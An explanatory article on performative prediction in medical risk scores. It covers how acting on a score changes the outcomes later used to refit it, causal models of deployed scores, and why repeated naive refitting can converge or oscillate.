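# How predictions change the outcomes they predict, and why refitted models can become unstable

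## How acting on a prediction changes the data

A risk score estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death, hospital readmission or loan default, from a person's known features. People compute risk scores to act on them, and their actions can change whether the outcome happens. Anyone who later checks the score against actual outcomes, or fits a new one, is therefore using data that the old score helped to produce. Researchers call a prediction's influence on the outcome it predicts "performativity", and have studied it most closely in medicine.

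*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for patients on a general ward with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Suppose it gives one patient a 50% risk, so doctors immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. The hospital's database then records a good outcome alongside the patient's age, temperature and laboratory values from when the model ran. An analyst who fits a new model to many such records will conclude that patients like this one are fairly safe, even though that is true only when they are treated urgently.

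A patient's covariates are the features that the outcome depends on, whether or not anyone records them. Native risk is the probability of the outcome under usual care when no score is in use. A treatment effect is a person's risk without an intervention minus their risk with it. If prompt fluids lower a 50% risk to 20%, the effect is 30 percentage points. Many scores in daily use are linked to a treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) gives three examples: a stroke score that guides the use of anticoagulants in people with an irregular heartbeat, a ten-year fracture score that informs osteoporosis treatment, and a suicide-risk model at the US Veterans Health Administration that triggers safety planning.

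Statisticians judge a score mainly on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a score of 20% has the event. Poor calibration does direct harm when treatment depends on a fixed threshold. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who suggest a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many men will be sent for biopsies they do not need. Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the c-statistic), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every estimate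 ruins calibration but does not change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

### Observing a variable and setting it

An invented example shows the general form of the analyst's mistake in the sepsis case. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 50% risk of some event if untreated and 20% if treated. The other 900 have a 5% risk if untreated and 2% if treated. Treating everybody would therefore result in 38 events, compared with 95 if nobody were treated. But doctors recognise the first group and treat only them, so the records show 20 events among the 100 treated patients (20%) and 45 among the 900 untreated ones (5%). A careless reader would conclude that treatment quadruples the risk.

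In the notation of causal inference, P(Y = 1 | T = 1) is the probability of the event among people observed to have had the treatment, which here is 20%. P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) is the probability of the event if everyone in the population were given the treatment, which here is 3.8%. The two differ because an observed treatment carries information about why the doctors chose it, while a treatment given to everyone does not.

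Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, apply the same notation to the score itself. Call the covariates X and the first score ρ₀. Analysts fit ρ₀ to data from a time without a score, so it estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given the covariates, which for a yes-or-no event is just its probability. After the hospital has put ρ₀ to use, a second score ρ₁ estimates something else:

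E[Y | X, do[ρ₀(X)]]

where do[ρ₀(X)] stands for the action "compute ρ₀(X) and distribute it". The extra term looks redundant, because anyone who knows X can work out ρ₀(X). But a number that nobody has computed cannot prompt a doctor to do anything. Distributing it opens a second causal path from the covariates to the outcome, one that runs through the people who read the score.

Suppose that in the invented example doctors could not identify the 100 high-risk patients, and treated nobody, until the hospital introduced ρ₀. ρ₀ gives those patients a 50% risk, so the doctors treat them all. ρ₁, fitted to data collected after treatment began, gives them 20%. Both scores are correct for the data they were fitted to. In naive updating, the hospital replaces ρ₀ with ρ₁ as though ρ₀ had had no effect. If doctors treat only patients with scores above 30%, the 100 patients now go untreated, and 50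 of them have the event instead of 20. The analyst cannot look up the right answer, because once every patient has a score, the risk without a score is a counterfactual that nobody observes.

### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

The sepsis forecast is self-defeating because it leads people to prevent the event it predicts. This also happens in practice. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* cites a 2022 evaluation of TREWS, a deployed sepsis system, which reported that the system lowered deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. A self-defeating model appears to overestimate risk when an evaluator compares its predictions with outcomes. If 100 patients have a score of 50% and 20 of them deteriorate, the model looks badly calibrated, even though its predictions led staff to prevent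 the other 30 expected cases.

A self-fulfilling prediction leads people to cause the predicted event. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. In their hypothetical case, a model fitted to data from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from this patient and others like them, and they die. When analysts refit the model in 2025, the estimate for the group falls to 0%.

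The ECMO model looks excellent to an evaluator because each death counts as a correct prediction. It is also harder to correct than the sepsis score. When naive updating lowers the sepsis score, doctors become less vigilant and the events return, which harms patients but shows up in the next batch of data. But as long as nobody in the ECMO group receives the treatment, no record can show that some of them would have survived with it, and improvements in the technology would go unnoticed.

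In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) distinguishes a self-fulfilling forecast from one that was simply right by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Some patients would die with or without ECMO, so a prediction of death does not cause their deaths. Others would have lived if the model had scored them at 15%. Both kinds of patient appear in the data as a low score followed by a death. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly take the outcome as proof that the belief was true from the start. Because the people involved cannot tell these cases apart, Biggs regards experiments that deliberately change the belief as the strongest evidence.

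### Why models need updating, and what the newest data contain

A hospital could avoid naive updating by never updating its model, but then the model would not be corrected for drift, meaning change in the population or in native risk that the model did not cause. Van Calster and colleagues report how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the beginning, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the observed mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the model was predicting nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC showed no systematic decline and stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

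Many writers use "drift" for any decay in a model's accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates exogenous shifts, such as the ageing of a population, from endogenous ones, which the model's own deployment causes. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. With EuroSCORE, better anaesthesia and aftercare would widen the gap between predicted and observed deaths, but so would surgeons taking special precautions with high-scoring patients, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. Exogenous drift is easier to identify in a set of research models for hospital-acquired kidney injury, which Davis and colleagues fitted to 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals and tested on admissions up to 2012. The models increasingly overestimated risk as the incidence of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and their predictions could not have caused this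 because no ward was acting on them.

The usual remedy for drift is to refit the model on recent data. BioMed Central's *Dynamic prediction models* (2018) argues that patients asking about their own risk would want an estimate based on the latest data rather than data from the distant past. Once a model is in use, however, the newest records reflect both today's population and medicine and what doctors did after reading the score. Records that predate the score show risk without its influence, but only as it was then. The score's influence may also change over time. Clinicians' readiness to engage with TREWS depended on their earlier experience of it, so two years of data from one unchanged model may reflect different degrees of reliance on it.

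Liley and colleagues give an example in which refitting a score distorts the estimated effect of a single covariate. A score for emergency hospital admission correctly reflects that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors read the scores and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. An analyst then fits a new score using covariates recorded before the doctors acted, when those patients were still on the drug, and outcomes recorded afterwards. The drug now looks harmless, or at least much safer than it is. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. The risk in an unvaccinated population motivates a mass vaccination campaign, which makes influenza look like a minor threat, and someone reading only the later figures might end the campaign.

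### From public forecasts to prognostic models

This worry predates machine learning. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed what was being forecast.

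In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named false predictions that come true because people act on them. His example is a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, have no effect on its orbit. Merton observed that self-fulfilling errors are hard to expose, because the person who made the prediction will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right. He mentions the opposite type, the "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true, only in a footnote.

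In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog, responded to Morgenstern. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people had reacted to it. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A public forecast is correct if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, at least one correct forecast must exist, because R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. For example, if treatment becomes steadily more intense as the forecast rises, so that R(p) = 0.5 − 0.3p, a forecast of about 38% comes true.

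This argument assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, and a treatment threshold breaks that assumption. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 30% or higher, and the actual risk is 20% for treated patients and 50% for the rest, then every forecast below 30% leads to an event rate of 50% and every forecast of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20%, so no forecast comes true. In economics, too, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

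Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise, and showed how to find suitable forecasts efficiently from data. Morgenstern was therefore wrong about what is possible, but a forecast that comes true may still be a poor one to act on. In the threshold example, a forecaster could give a third of the patients a score just under 30% and the rest exactly 30%. Thirty per cent of the patients would then have the event, and the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who rounds the scores to whole percentages, but a third of the patients would go untreated for no medical reason. Perdomo also warns that forecasts which shape their outcomes can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation between people.

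These debates had little influence on statistics and machine learning, whose standard theory assumes that a model has no effect on the data. In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* that medical prognostic models would become "victims of their own success", because the better a model and its interventions work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They doubted that refitting was always the best response, and recommended including the interventions in the model and monitoring its performance closely.

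In a letter to the same journal, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agreed about the problem but disputed part of the proposed solution. They argued that adding treatments, or stand-ins for them, to a prediction model is not enough. Doctors choose treatments in response to a patient's condition, the treatments then change that condition, and standard regression cannot separate these two effects. Clinicians need an alert to give the "treatment-naïve" risk, which is the risk if nobody intervenes, and estimating it takes explicit causal methods. Without them, they warned, a model will class high-risk patients as low-risk because similar patients in the past received treatment, and updating a successful model makes this worse. Treatment-naïve risk is close to native risk but not identical, since usual care without a score already includes some treatment.

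In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction by letting the distribution of the data depend on the model in use, and gave conditions under which repeated retraining converges. In 2021 Liley and colleagues described the medical loop with an explicit causal model, and found that repeated naive updating may converge on a score that predicts its own effect or oscillate indefinitely between two values.

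## A causal model of a score in use

The action "compute ρ₀(X) and distribute it" covers several steps. A doctor reads the score and may change a prescription, which may change the patient's risk. Liley and colleagues model these steps separately, using a yearly score for emergency hospital admission as their example. Rahimian and colleagues fitted that score in 2018 to electronic health records in England. Doctors there did not commonly use such scores, so the scores did not influence the admissions in those records.

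In the illustration, analysts compute every patient's score in January and send it to family doctors, who make any changes to care by the start of February. The outcome is an emergency admission between February and November. In December the analysts fit a new score to the year's records, and they start using it the following January.

### The parts of the model

An epoch here is one year. Epoch 0 has no score, and in every later epoch e the doctors see ρₑ₋₁, the score from the previous epoch. At t = 0 in each epoch, the analysts record a patient's covariates, Xₑ(0), and compute scores. Xₑ(1) is the patient's covariates at t = 1, after any intervention. The covariates fall into three groups, because doctors cannot change everything the score uses and can change some things it does not use.

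| Symbol | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Xˢ | Fixed covariates: the score uses them, but nobody can change them in time | Age, time since the last emergency admission |
| Xᵃ | Actionable covariates: the score uses them and doctors can change them | Current medication |
| Xˡ | Latent covariates: they affect the outcome, but the score does not use them | Blood pressure, heart function |
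| Y | The outcome, 1 or 0 | Emergency admission between February and November |
| f(xˢ, xᵃ, xˡ) | The probability that Y = 1 given the covariates at t = 1, which is the native risk if no score is in use | Chance of admission at this age, on these drugs, with this blood pressure |
| gᵃ(ρ, xᵃ) and gˡ(ρ, xˡ) | Intervention functions: the new values of the actionable and latent covariates once doctors have responded to ρ | Stopping a drug, treating high blood pressure |
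| ρₑ(xˢ, xᵃ) | The score fitted in epoch e | The model fitted each December |

Some invented numbers show how the functions fit together. Suppose patients in their eighties who had an emergency admission last year have a 10% risk of another if they neither take a certain drug nor have high blood pressure. The drug adds 10 percentage points and high blood pressure adds 20, so f ranges from 10% to 40%. Half of these patients have high blood pressure, whether or not they take the drug.

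In epoch 0 nobody intervenes, so X₀(1) = X₀(0). The analysts do not have the patients' blood pressures, so ρ₀ averages over them, giving 30% for patients on the drug (half at 40%, half at 20%) and 20% for the others (half at 30%, half at 10%). The 10-point gap is the drug's true effect.

In epoch 1 the doctors stop the drug for anyone with a score of 25% or more and leave blood pressure alone. So gᵃ(30%, on the drug) = off the drug, while gˡ returns every blood pressure unchanged. Patients who were on the drug in January now have the same risk as patients off it, 20% on average. But the January records still list them as taking it, so according to ρ₁ the drug has no effect. If the doctors had also treated high blood pressure in the patients they took off the drug, those patients' admission rate would have been 10%, and the drug would have appeared to halve the risk.

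### Before and after deployment

Liley and colleagues draw the model as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Before deployment, the covariates do not change between t = 0 and t = 1. Each group of covariates has an arrow from its value at t = 0 to its value at t = 1, and another from there to the outcome. The analysts fit ρ₀ to the covariates recorded in January and the outcomes, but no arrow leads from ρ₀ back to the patients of epoch 0.

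After deployment, the recorded January covariates also have arrows to the patient's score, and the score has arrows to medication and blood pressure at t = 1, but not to age. Age now affects the outcome by two routes. It raises the risk directly, because older people fall ill more often, and lowers it through the score, because a higher score prompts a doctor to stop the drug. A refitted score combines the two effects, so it can understate the danger of old age even though doctors can't change a patient's age.

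The arrows translate into a formula for what each score estimates. The first is

ρ₀(xˢ, xᵃ) ≈ E[f(xˢ, xᵃ, Xˡ)]

where the expectation runs over the latent covariates of people with those recorded values. The second is

ρ₁(xˢ, xᵃ) ≈ E[f(xˢ, gᵃ(ρ₀, xᵃ), gˡ(ρ₀, Xˡ))]

where ρ₀ is short for ρ₀(xˢ, xᵃ). This is E[Y | X, do[ρ₀(X)]] written out in full, with the two intervention functions in place of the do-term. It equals the first expression only if the interventions leave the average risk of such patients unchanged. Repeating the substitution every year gives the update map, which leads from each score to the next.

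Without the do-term, the expression E[Y | X] is ambiguous, because a regression of outcomes on covariates estimates some conditional average whichever year the data come from. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, remove the ambiguity by adding a switch to the model. When the switch is off, nobody publishes the score and it cannot affect the outcome, even if a computer is calculating it in the background. They define performative bias as the difference that the switch makes:

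E[Y | X, do(publish the score)] − E[Y | X, do(publish no score)]

In the hospital example, this is −10 percentage points for patients on the drug and zero for the others. Boeken and colleagues call its average over all patients the deployment effect. If a fifth of the patients take the drug, publishing ρ₀ lowers the admission rate from 22% to 20%. The same quantity therefore measures the score's benefit to patients and misleads the analysts in December.

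### Which assumptions are doubtful

The model starts every epoch with new people, who are independent of those in earlier epochs and have the same mix of covariates. A real practice sees many of the same patients each January, and those it took off the drug will probably still be off it. Liley and colleagues justify the assumption by suggesting that interventions may have worn off by the next epoch, or that the score may only redistribute a fixed amount of care, so that the population as a whole looks much the same. Redistribution is less plausible for a dangerous drug than for, say, clinic appointments, because doctors in the hospital example would have to accept higher doses in patients with low scores. A supplement to the paper describes an alternative in which interventions are permanent and the same patients return, so that Xₑ₊₁(0) = Xₑ(1).

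Independence also fails if a model learns continuously. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* deals with models and treatment thresholds that update with each new patient. Earlier patients then influence the scores, and therefore the treatment, of later ones.

The model also assumes that without a score the actionable and latent covariates stay the same between t = 0 and t = 1, so any change must be a response to the score. This may do little harm over a month, but over a longer interval blood pressure drifts upwards and doctors adjust prescriptions for reasons unrelated to the score. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that risk factors change after a first visit only because of intervention, and lists it as a limitation. Dropping the assumption would require a model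 of how risk factors develop in people who receive no intervention, and suitable data are hard to obtain.

The outcome in the model depends only on the covariates at t = 1, however the patient came to have them. Someone who stopped the drug in January has the same risk as someone who never took it, and a blood pressure lowered by tablets counts the same as a naturally low one. Liley and colleagues concede that this assumption may be unrealistic. It also rules out a score that affects the outcome without changing the patient. An emergency admission is partly a decision, and a hospital doctor who sees a high score may admit someone they would otherwise have sent home. The doctor's caution could be called a latent covariate only by stretching the term a long way.

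The intervention functions are also simpler than real doctors' decisions. The function gᵃ depends only on the score and the medication, so two patients with the same score and prescription receive the same treatment even if one is 60 and the other 85. In the model, treating blood pressure cannot change the medication list, although in practice it usually would. The function g is also deterministic, whereas two doctors may respond differently to the same score. For their analysis of repeated updating, Liley and colleagues also require higher scores to prompt larger interventions, and f and g to be smooth, which rules out a cut-off at 25%.

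The model's assumptions about data are that analysts see covariates only at t = 0 and fit each score to the latest epoch alone. A hospital could change both practices. With electronic records, it could also look up February's prescriptions, and it could keep old data and fit the score to several years at once. If it pooled years, analysts would have to work out how much of any change is due to drift and how much to the score. Liley and colleagues list the long-term consequences of pooling as an open problem.

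Finally, f and g stay the same from year to year in much of the analysis, so any problems that arise under this assumption cannot be due to drift. The assumption looks odd in a model of updating, since a hospital whose patients never changed would have little reason to refit its score.

### Why the records do not reveal g

Analysts who knew g could correct the second score. They would work out each patient's covariates at t = 1 and fit f to those. But covariates from before the intervention and outcomes from after it do not determine g. Liley (2021), in *Stacking interventions for equitable outcomes*, proves this with an example in which the risk depends only on the sum of two covariates, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the intervention replaces them with

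αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ and (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂

for some number α. The new values add up to x₁ + x₂ whatever α is. If α is 1, the intervention does nothing, and if α is 0, it swaps the two values, but a patient with given starting covariates has the same risk in either case. No quantity of such records could therefore reveal α. (Liley uses tanh(x₁ + x₂) as the risk. This is negative when the sum is negative, so it is not always a valid probability, but any function of the sum gives the same result.)

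None of these interventions changes anyone's risk, but the same confusion can arise between interventions that do, and there it can do harm. In the hospital example, if the doctors stop the drug in patients with scores of 25% or more, the admission rate in that group falls from 30% to 20%. If they instead continue the drug and bring every high blood pressure down to normal, the rate also falls to 20%, because everyone in the group now has the risk of a patient on the drug with normal blood pressure. The doctors could then halve the remaining admissions by treating blood pressure in the first case, or by stopping the drug in the second. But the December records look identical in both cases, so the analysts cannot tell the doctors which of the two would work.

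If native risk has not drifted, the records show the total effect of the score on each kind of patient, which is ρ₁ minus ρ₀. This is enough to evaluate the score already in use, but not to predict what a different score would do, because patients with the same recorded covariates have all received the same score. For example, no patient on the drug had a score of 20%, so the data can't show how doctors would treat such a patient at that score.

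Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this result. They want to know E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the expected outcome for someone with covariates x if they were given the prediction ŷ. If the deployed model is a fixed function of the covariates, the data do not determine this quantity, even when the analyst has a record of every prediction. Suppose that the outcome is ax + bŷ, that the deployed model is ŷ = 2x, and that outcomes rise by 3 for each unit of x. Then a = 3 and b = 0 fit the data perfectly, which would mean that the prediction has no effect, but so do a = 1 and b = 1, which would mean that it accounts for two thirds of the slope.

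Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe three situations in which recorded predictions are enough to estimate how a prediction affects the outcome. In the first, the predictions contain random noise. In the second, the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between covariates and outcome. If that relation is linear and the predictions follow a curve, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the predictions. In the third, the model sorts people into a few classes, and a jump in outcomes at the boundary between classes shows the effect of the label. The last two also require the prediction to have the same effect at all values of the covariates. That is doubtful in medicine, where a warning helps a patient with a treatable condition more than one without. In simulations based on US census data, where none of the three conditions held, adding the prediction as an input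 made forecasts of outcomes under a newly deployed model less accurate.

Boeken and colleagues instead look for variables that transmit all of the score's influence, such as the doctor's action. If a hospital measures these variables both with and without the score in use, it can estimate what happens in one situation from data on the other. In the hospital example, February's medication and blood pressure would be suitable variables.

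### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues describe the loop in much less detail. Their distribution map takes the parameters θ of a deployed model and returns D(θ), the distribution of covariates and outcomes while the model is in use. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. The hospital model fits this form if θ describes the score and D(θ) is the joint distribution of January covariates and the outcomes that follow.

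The distribution map D combines the effects of f, g and the latent covariates without representing them separately. A hospital whose doctors stop the drug can therefore have the same D as one whose doctors treat blood pressure. This missing detail doesn't matter for studying whether retraining converges, because the convergence theorems depend mainly on how strongly the data react to a change in the model. But someone deciding what the doctors should do needs it.

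In return, the map covers cases that the hospital model excludes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan applicants who change their payment patterns to get a better credit score, which changes the covariates themselves. Researchers call this strategic classification. Another of its examples is a navigation system that directs so many drivers to the fastest road that the road becomes congested. Each driver's journey time then depends on the advice other drivers received.

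Under the distribution map, the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever models came before it, and the map doesn't show how long people take to react. Brown and colleagues therefore introduced a transition map, which depends on the current distribution Q as well as on the model. In a simple version, a share λ of the population stays as it was at each step and the rest reacts to the new model, so the next distribution is λQ + (1 − λ)D(θ). Modeling patients who stay off a drug from one year to the next requires a map of this kind. Both kinds of map are hard to measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a distribution map from real deployments, since each additional point would require putting another model into use and waiting for people to react.

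### Outcome performativity

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a narrower case, in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not their covariates. Each person's covariates x are drawn from a fixed distribution. The person receives a prediction ŷ, and their outcome is 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ). Their example is the early warning systems that US school districts use to identify students at risk of not graduating. A warning may improve a student's chance of graduating by getting them extra help, but it cannot change their earlier test scores.

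Under its main assumptions, the model of Liley and colleagues belongs to this class. Averaging over the latent covariates gives

p*(x, ŷ) = E[f(xˢ, gᵃ(ŷ, xᵃ), gˡ(ŷ, Xˡ))]

where x stands for the covariates recorded in January. Medication does change between January and February, but the analysts never see the later value, so in their data only the outcome reacts. With p* in hand, one could work out what would happen to a patient under any score, though still not whether the doctors had achieved it by stopping a drug or by treating blood pressure.

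Someone who knew p* could also choose the best prediction for each person separately, for any aim. If the aim is accuracy, measured by squared error, the best prediction is the one that comes closest to the outcome it leads to. If the aim is for as many students as possible to graduate, the best prediction is the one that brings the most effective help, even if it is inaccurate. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single, fairly simple function can encode nearly optimal decisions for many such aims at once, however complicated p* is. Their algorithm for learning that function needs data in which people received their predictions at random.

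Random predictions also offer a way to test whether a prediction has any effect at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving each person a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the event rates are p and q, their estimate of the minimum size of each group, for a chi-squared test at the 5% level, is

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

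If a high-risk label lowered admissions from 10% to 8%, each group would need about 1,570 patients for the expected difference to just reach the threshold for significance. At that size, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. In a hospital, assigning labels by coin flip would mean labeling some very sick patients as safe.

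The narrower framework leaves out changes in who appears in the data, so it cannot represent a practice whose patients arrive next January already off the drug. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in a school with a limited budget, where helping one student leaves less for another. It fails in a family practice too, because the doctor's time is limited.

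### A decision process with hidden parts

Liley and colleagues recast their model as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions repeatedly in a system one can only partly observe. The score's purpose, which neither the distribution map nor p* specifies, is now to minimise the rate of events in the next epoch. A fuller version would also limit the cost of intervening. The state in each epoch is the covariates at both moments and the outcomes, (Xₑ(0), Xₑ(1), Yₑ), and the action is the choice of the score ρₑ. The analysts observe the recorded January covariates and the outcomes, but not the latent covariates or anything at t = 1.

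A policy in this framework is a rule for choosing the next score based on what the analysts have seen. Naive updating is the policy of always choosing the score that best fits the latest data, regardless of how many admissions will follow. The framework can also include patients who return each year.

Liley gives a second formulation for the individual patient. The state is the patient's covariates, and an action is an instruction to doctors to respond as though the risk were ρ. The aim is to bring the patient's risk close to an acceptable level. Doctors respond to several scores in succession before anyone observes the outcome, whereas in a typical process of this kind an observation follows every action.

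The decision-process form is hard to solve. Most methods with firm guarantees need a state that a few numbers can describe, but here the state includes the covariates of a whole population. If every epoch starts with new people, the past affects the future only through the choice of score, so analysts have little to plan ahead for. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the equivalent case of the distribution map to a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, except that the analysts see all the data a model gives rise to, not just its payoff. The framework also does not supply the missing g. Without further assumptions or measurements, analysts can learn how doctors respond to a different score only by deploying it, and each attempt takes a full epoch.

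## What repeated naive refitting does

In the hospital example, doctors stop a drug for any patient with a score of 25% or more. The first score for patients taking the drug is 30%, so the doctors stop it, and the admission rate among these patients falls from 30% to 20%. The second score is therefore 20%. When similar patients arrive in January, the doctors leave them on the drug, and 30% are admitted. The third score is 30% again, and the fourth will be 20%. Every second year, ten more patients in each hundred are admitted than if the hospital had kept its first score.

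The analysts make no statistical error, since each score matches the admission rate in the records they fitted it to. If doctors respond more gradually, the scores may instead settle on a single value, as Liley and colleagues show.

### The update map

Consider all patients with the same recorded covariates, and let h(z) be their average risk once doctors have responded to a score of z. The function h is the update map. It is Kim and Perdomo's p* with the covariates held fixed. The patients in epoch e + 1 receive the score ρₑ, so their event rate is h(ρₑ). If the analysts fit the next score perfectly, it equals that rate:

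ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

A perfect fit requires many patients of each kind and a model flexible enough to give each kind its own value. The equation also relies on the earlier assumptions that new patients with the same mix of covariates arrive in every epoch and that f and g stay the same. If doctors do nothing extra for a patient whose score is zero, then h(0) is the native risk, which is also the first score, ρ₀.

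Each kind of patient has a separate update map. In the hospital example, h is constant at 20% for patients who are not on the drug, because the doctors have nothing to stop. For most patients h decreases, because a higher score brings more help, which lowers the risk. This holds at every level of blood pressure, so it also holds for the average the analysts see, which is taken over blood pressures.

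In the ECMO case described by Balcarcel and colleagues, by contrast, a higher predicted risk of death leads the hospital to withhold treatment, so the update map is increasing and the scores move in one direction instead of swinging. A predicted risk of death of 91% becomes 100% and stays there. An increasing map can also have several resting points, so the starting score can determine where the sequence ends. Doctors might instead treat patients at moderate risk intensively and consider those at the highest risk beyond help. In that case h would first fall and then rise, and repeated updating could lead to longer cycles or to no regular pattern.

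### A linear response

The simplest decreasing map is a straight line, h(z) = 0.6 − bz. These patients have a native risk of 60%, and each percentage point on the score prompts enough help to lower their risk by b percentage points. A score z* that returns unchanged from an update is a fixed point of h. Here 0.6 − bz* = z*, so z* = 0.6/(1 + b). Subtracting z* from both sides of the recursion gives

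ρₑ₊₁ − z* = −b(ρₑ − z*)

so each refit moves the score to the other side of the fixed point and multiplies its distance from it by b.

With b = 0.5, doctors see 60% in the first year with a score and help these patients a great deal, and 30% have the event. Refitting lowers the score to 30%, so the next year doctors give half as much help, and 45% have the event. The year after that they see 45%, and 37.5% have the event. The score and the event rate both eventually settle at 40%. If the hospital had kept the first score, the rate would have stayed at 30%, so every later version serves these patients worse than the first.

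With b = 1, the help prompted by a score of 60% prevents every event. The second score is therefore zero, which prompts no help, and 60% of the next year's patients have the event. The scores alternate between 0.6 and 0 indefinitely. The fixed point is 0.3, but the scores never approach it. They would stay at 0.3 only if they started there. A start at 0.5, for example, leads to 0.1 and back to 0.5.

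Convergence may also take too long to be useful in practice. With b = 0.5, the score comes within one percentage point of the fixed point after five refits. With b = 0.9, it takes 32 refits. At one refit a year, that is 32 years, longer than most hospitals keep a record system. For most of that time, patients would experience much the same thing as if the alternation never ended.

Economists know this recursion as the cobweb model. Farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price. A high price leads to a large harvest, which brings the price down, so farmers plant less and the price rises again. The fluctuations die away or persist depending on how strongly supply responds to price compared with demand.

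### Why the scores settle or alternate

The linear map has exactly one fixed point, and so does any continuous decreasing h. At least one exists by the argument Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used for public forecasts. There is only one because h(z) − z falls as z rises, so it can equal zero only once.

A fixed point can exist without the scores reaching it. Looking at two updates at a time shows where they go. Because h is decreasing, one update reverses the order of any two different scores, and a second update restores it. The two-step map h(h(z)) is therefore increasing.

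The even-numbered scores, ρ₀, ρ₂, ρ₄ and so on, never change direction. If ρ₂ is below ρ₀, applying the two-step map to both shows that ρ₄ is below ρ₂, and repeating the step shows that the sequence keeps falling. If ρ₂ is above ρ₀, the sequence keeps rising in the same way. Because the scores stay between 0 and 1, the sequence approaches a limit. The odd-numbered scores approach a limit too. If the two limits are equal, the scores converge to the fixed point. If they differ, h maps each limit to the other, and the scores tend towards an alternation between them.

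In medicine, the first score is the native risk, and no later score can be higher, because help only lowers the risk. The even-numbered scores therefore start above the fixed point and fall, while the odd-numbered scores start below it and rise, so successive versions of the model err in opposite directions. An analyst who compares only the two latest versions will see a large fall or rise in risk, and may well look for its cause in the population.

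Liley and colleagues prove this result as Theorem 1 of their paper. The first condition is that a higher score leads to more intervention and that intervention lowers the risk. Under this condition, repeated refitting can only converge or alternate. The second condition concerns the strength of the response, measured by the slope of h, and determines which of the two happens.

### How strong a response causes alternation

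A slope of −1 means that one extra percentage point on the score lowers the actual risk by one percentage point. Suppose the scores alternate between a low value a and a high value b. Then h(a) = b and h(b) = a, so the risk falls by b − a as the score rises from a to b, and the average slope between the two values is −1. If the slope is between −1 and 0 everywhere, no such pair can exist, and the scores converge from any start. If the slope is steeper than −1 at the fixed point, a score close to the fixed point moves further away with each update, so the scores settle into an alternation unless one lands exactly on the fixed point.

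When the slope at the fixed point is exactly −1, the slope alone does not determine whether the scores converge. In the linear case with b = 1 they never converge, but if the response becomes less steep on either side of the fixed point, the swings can shrink to zero, though very slowly.

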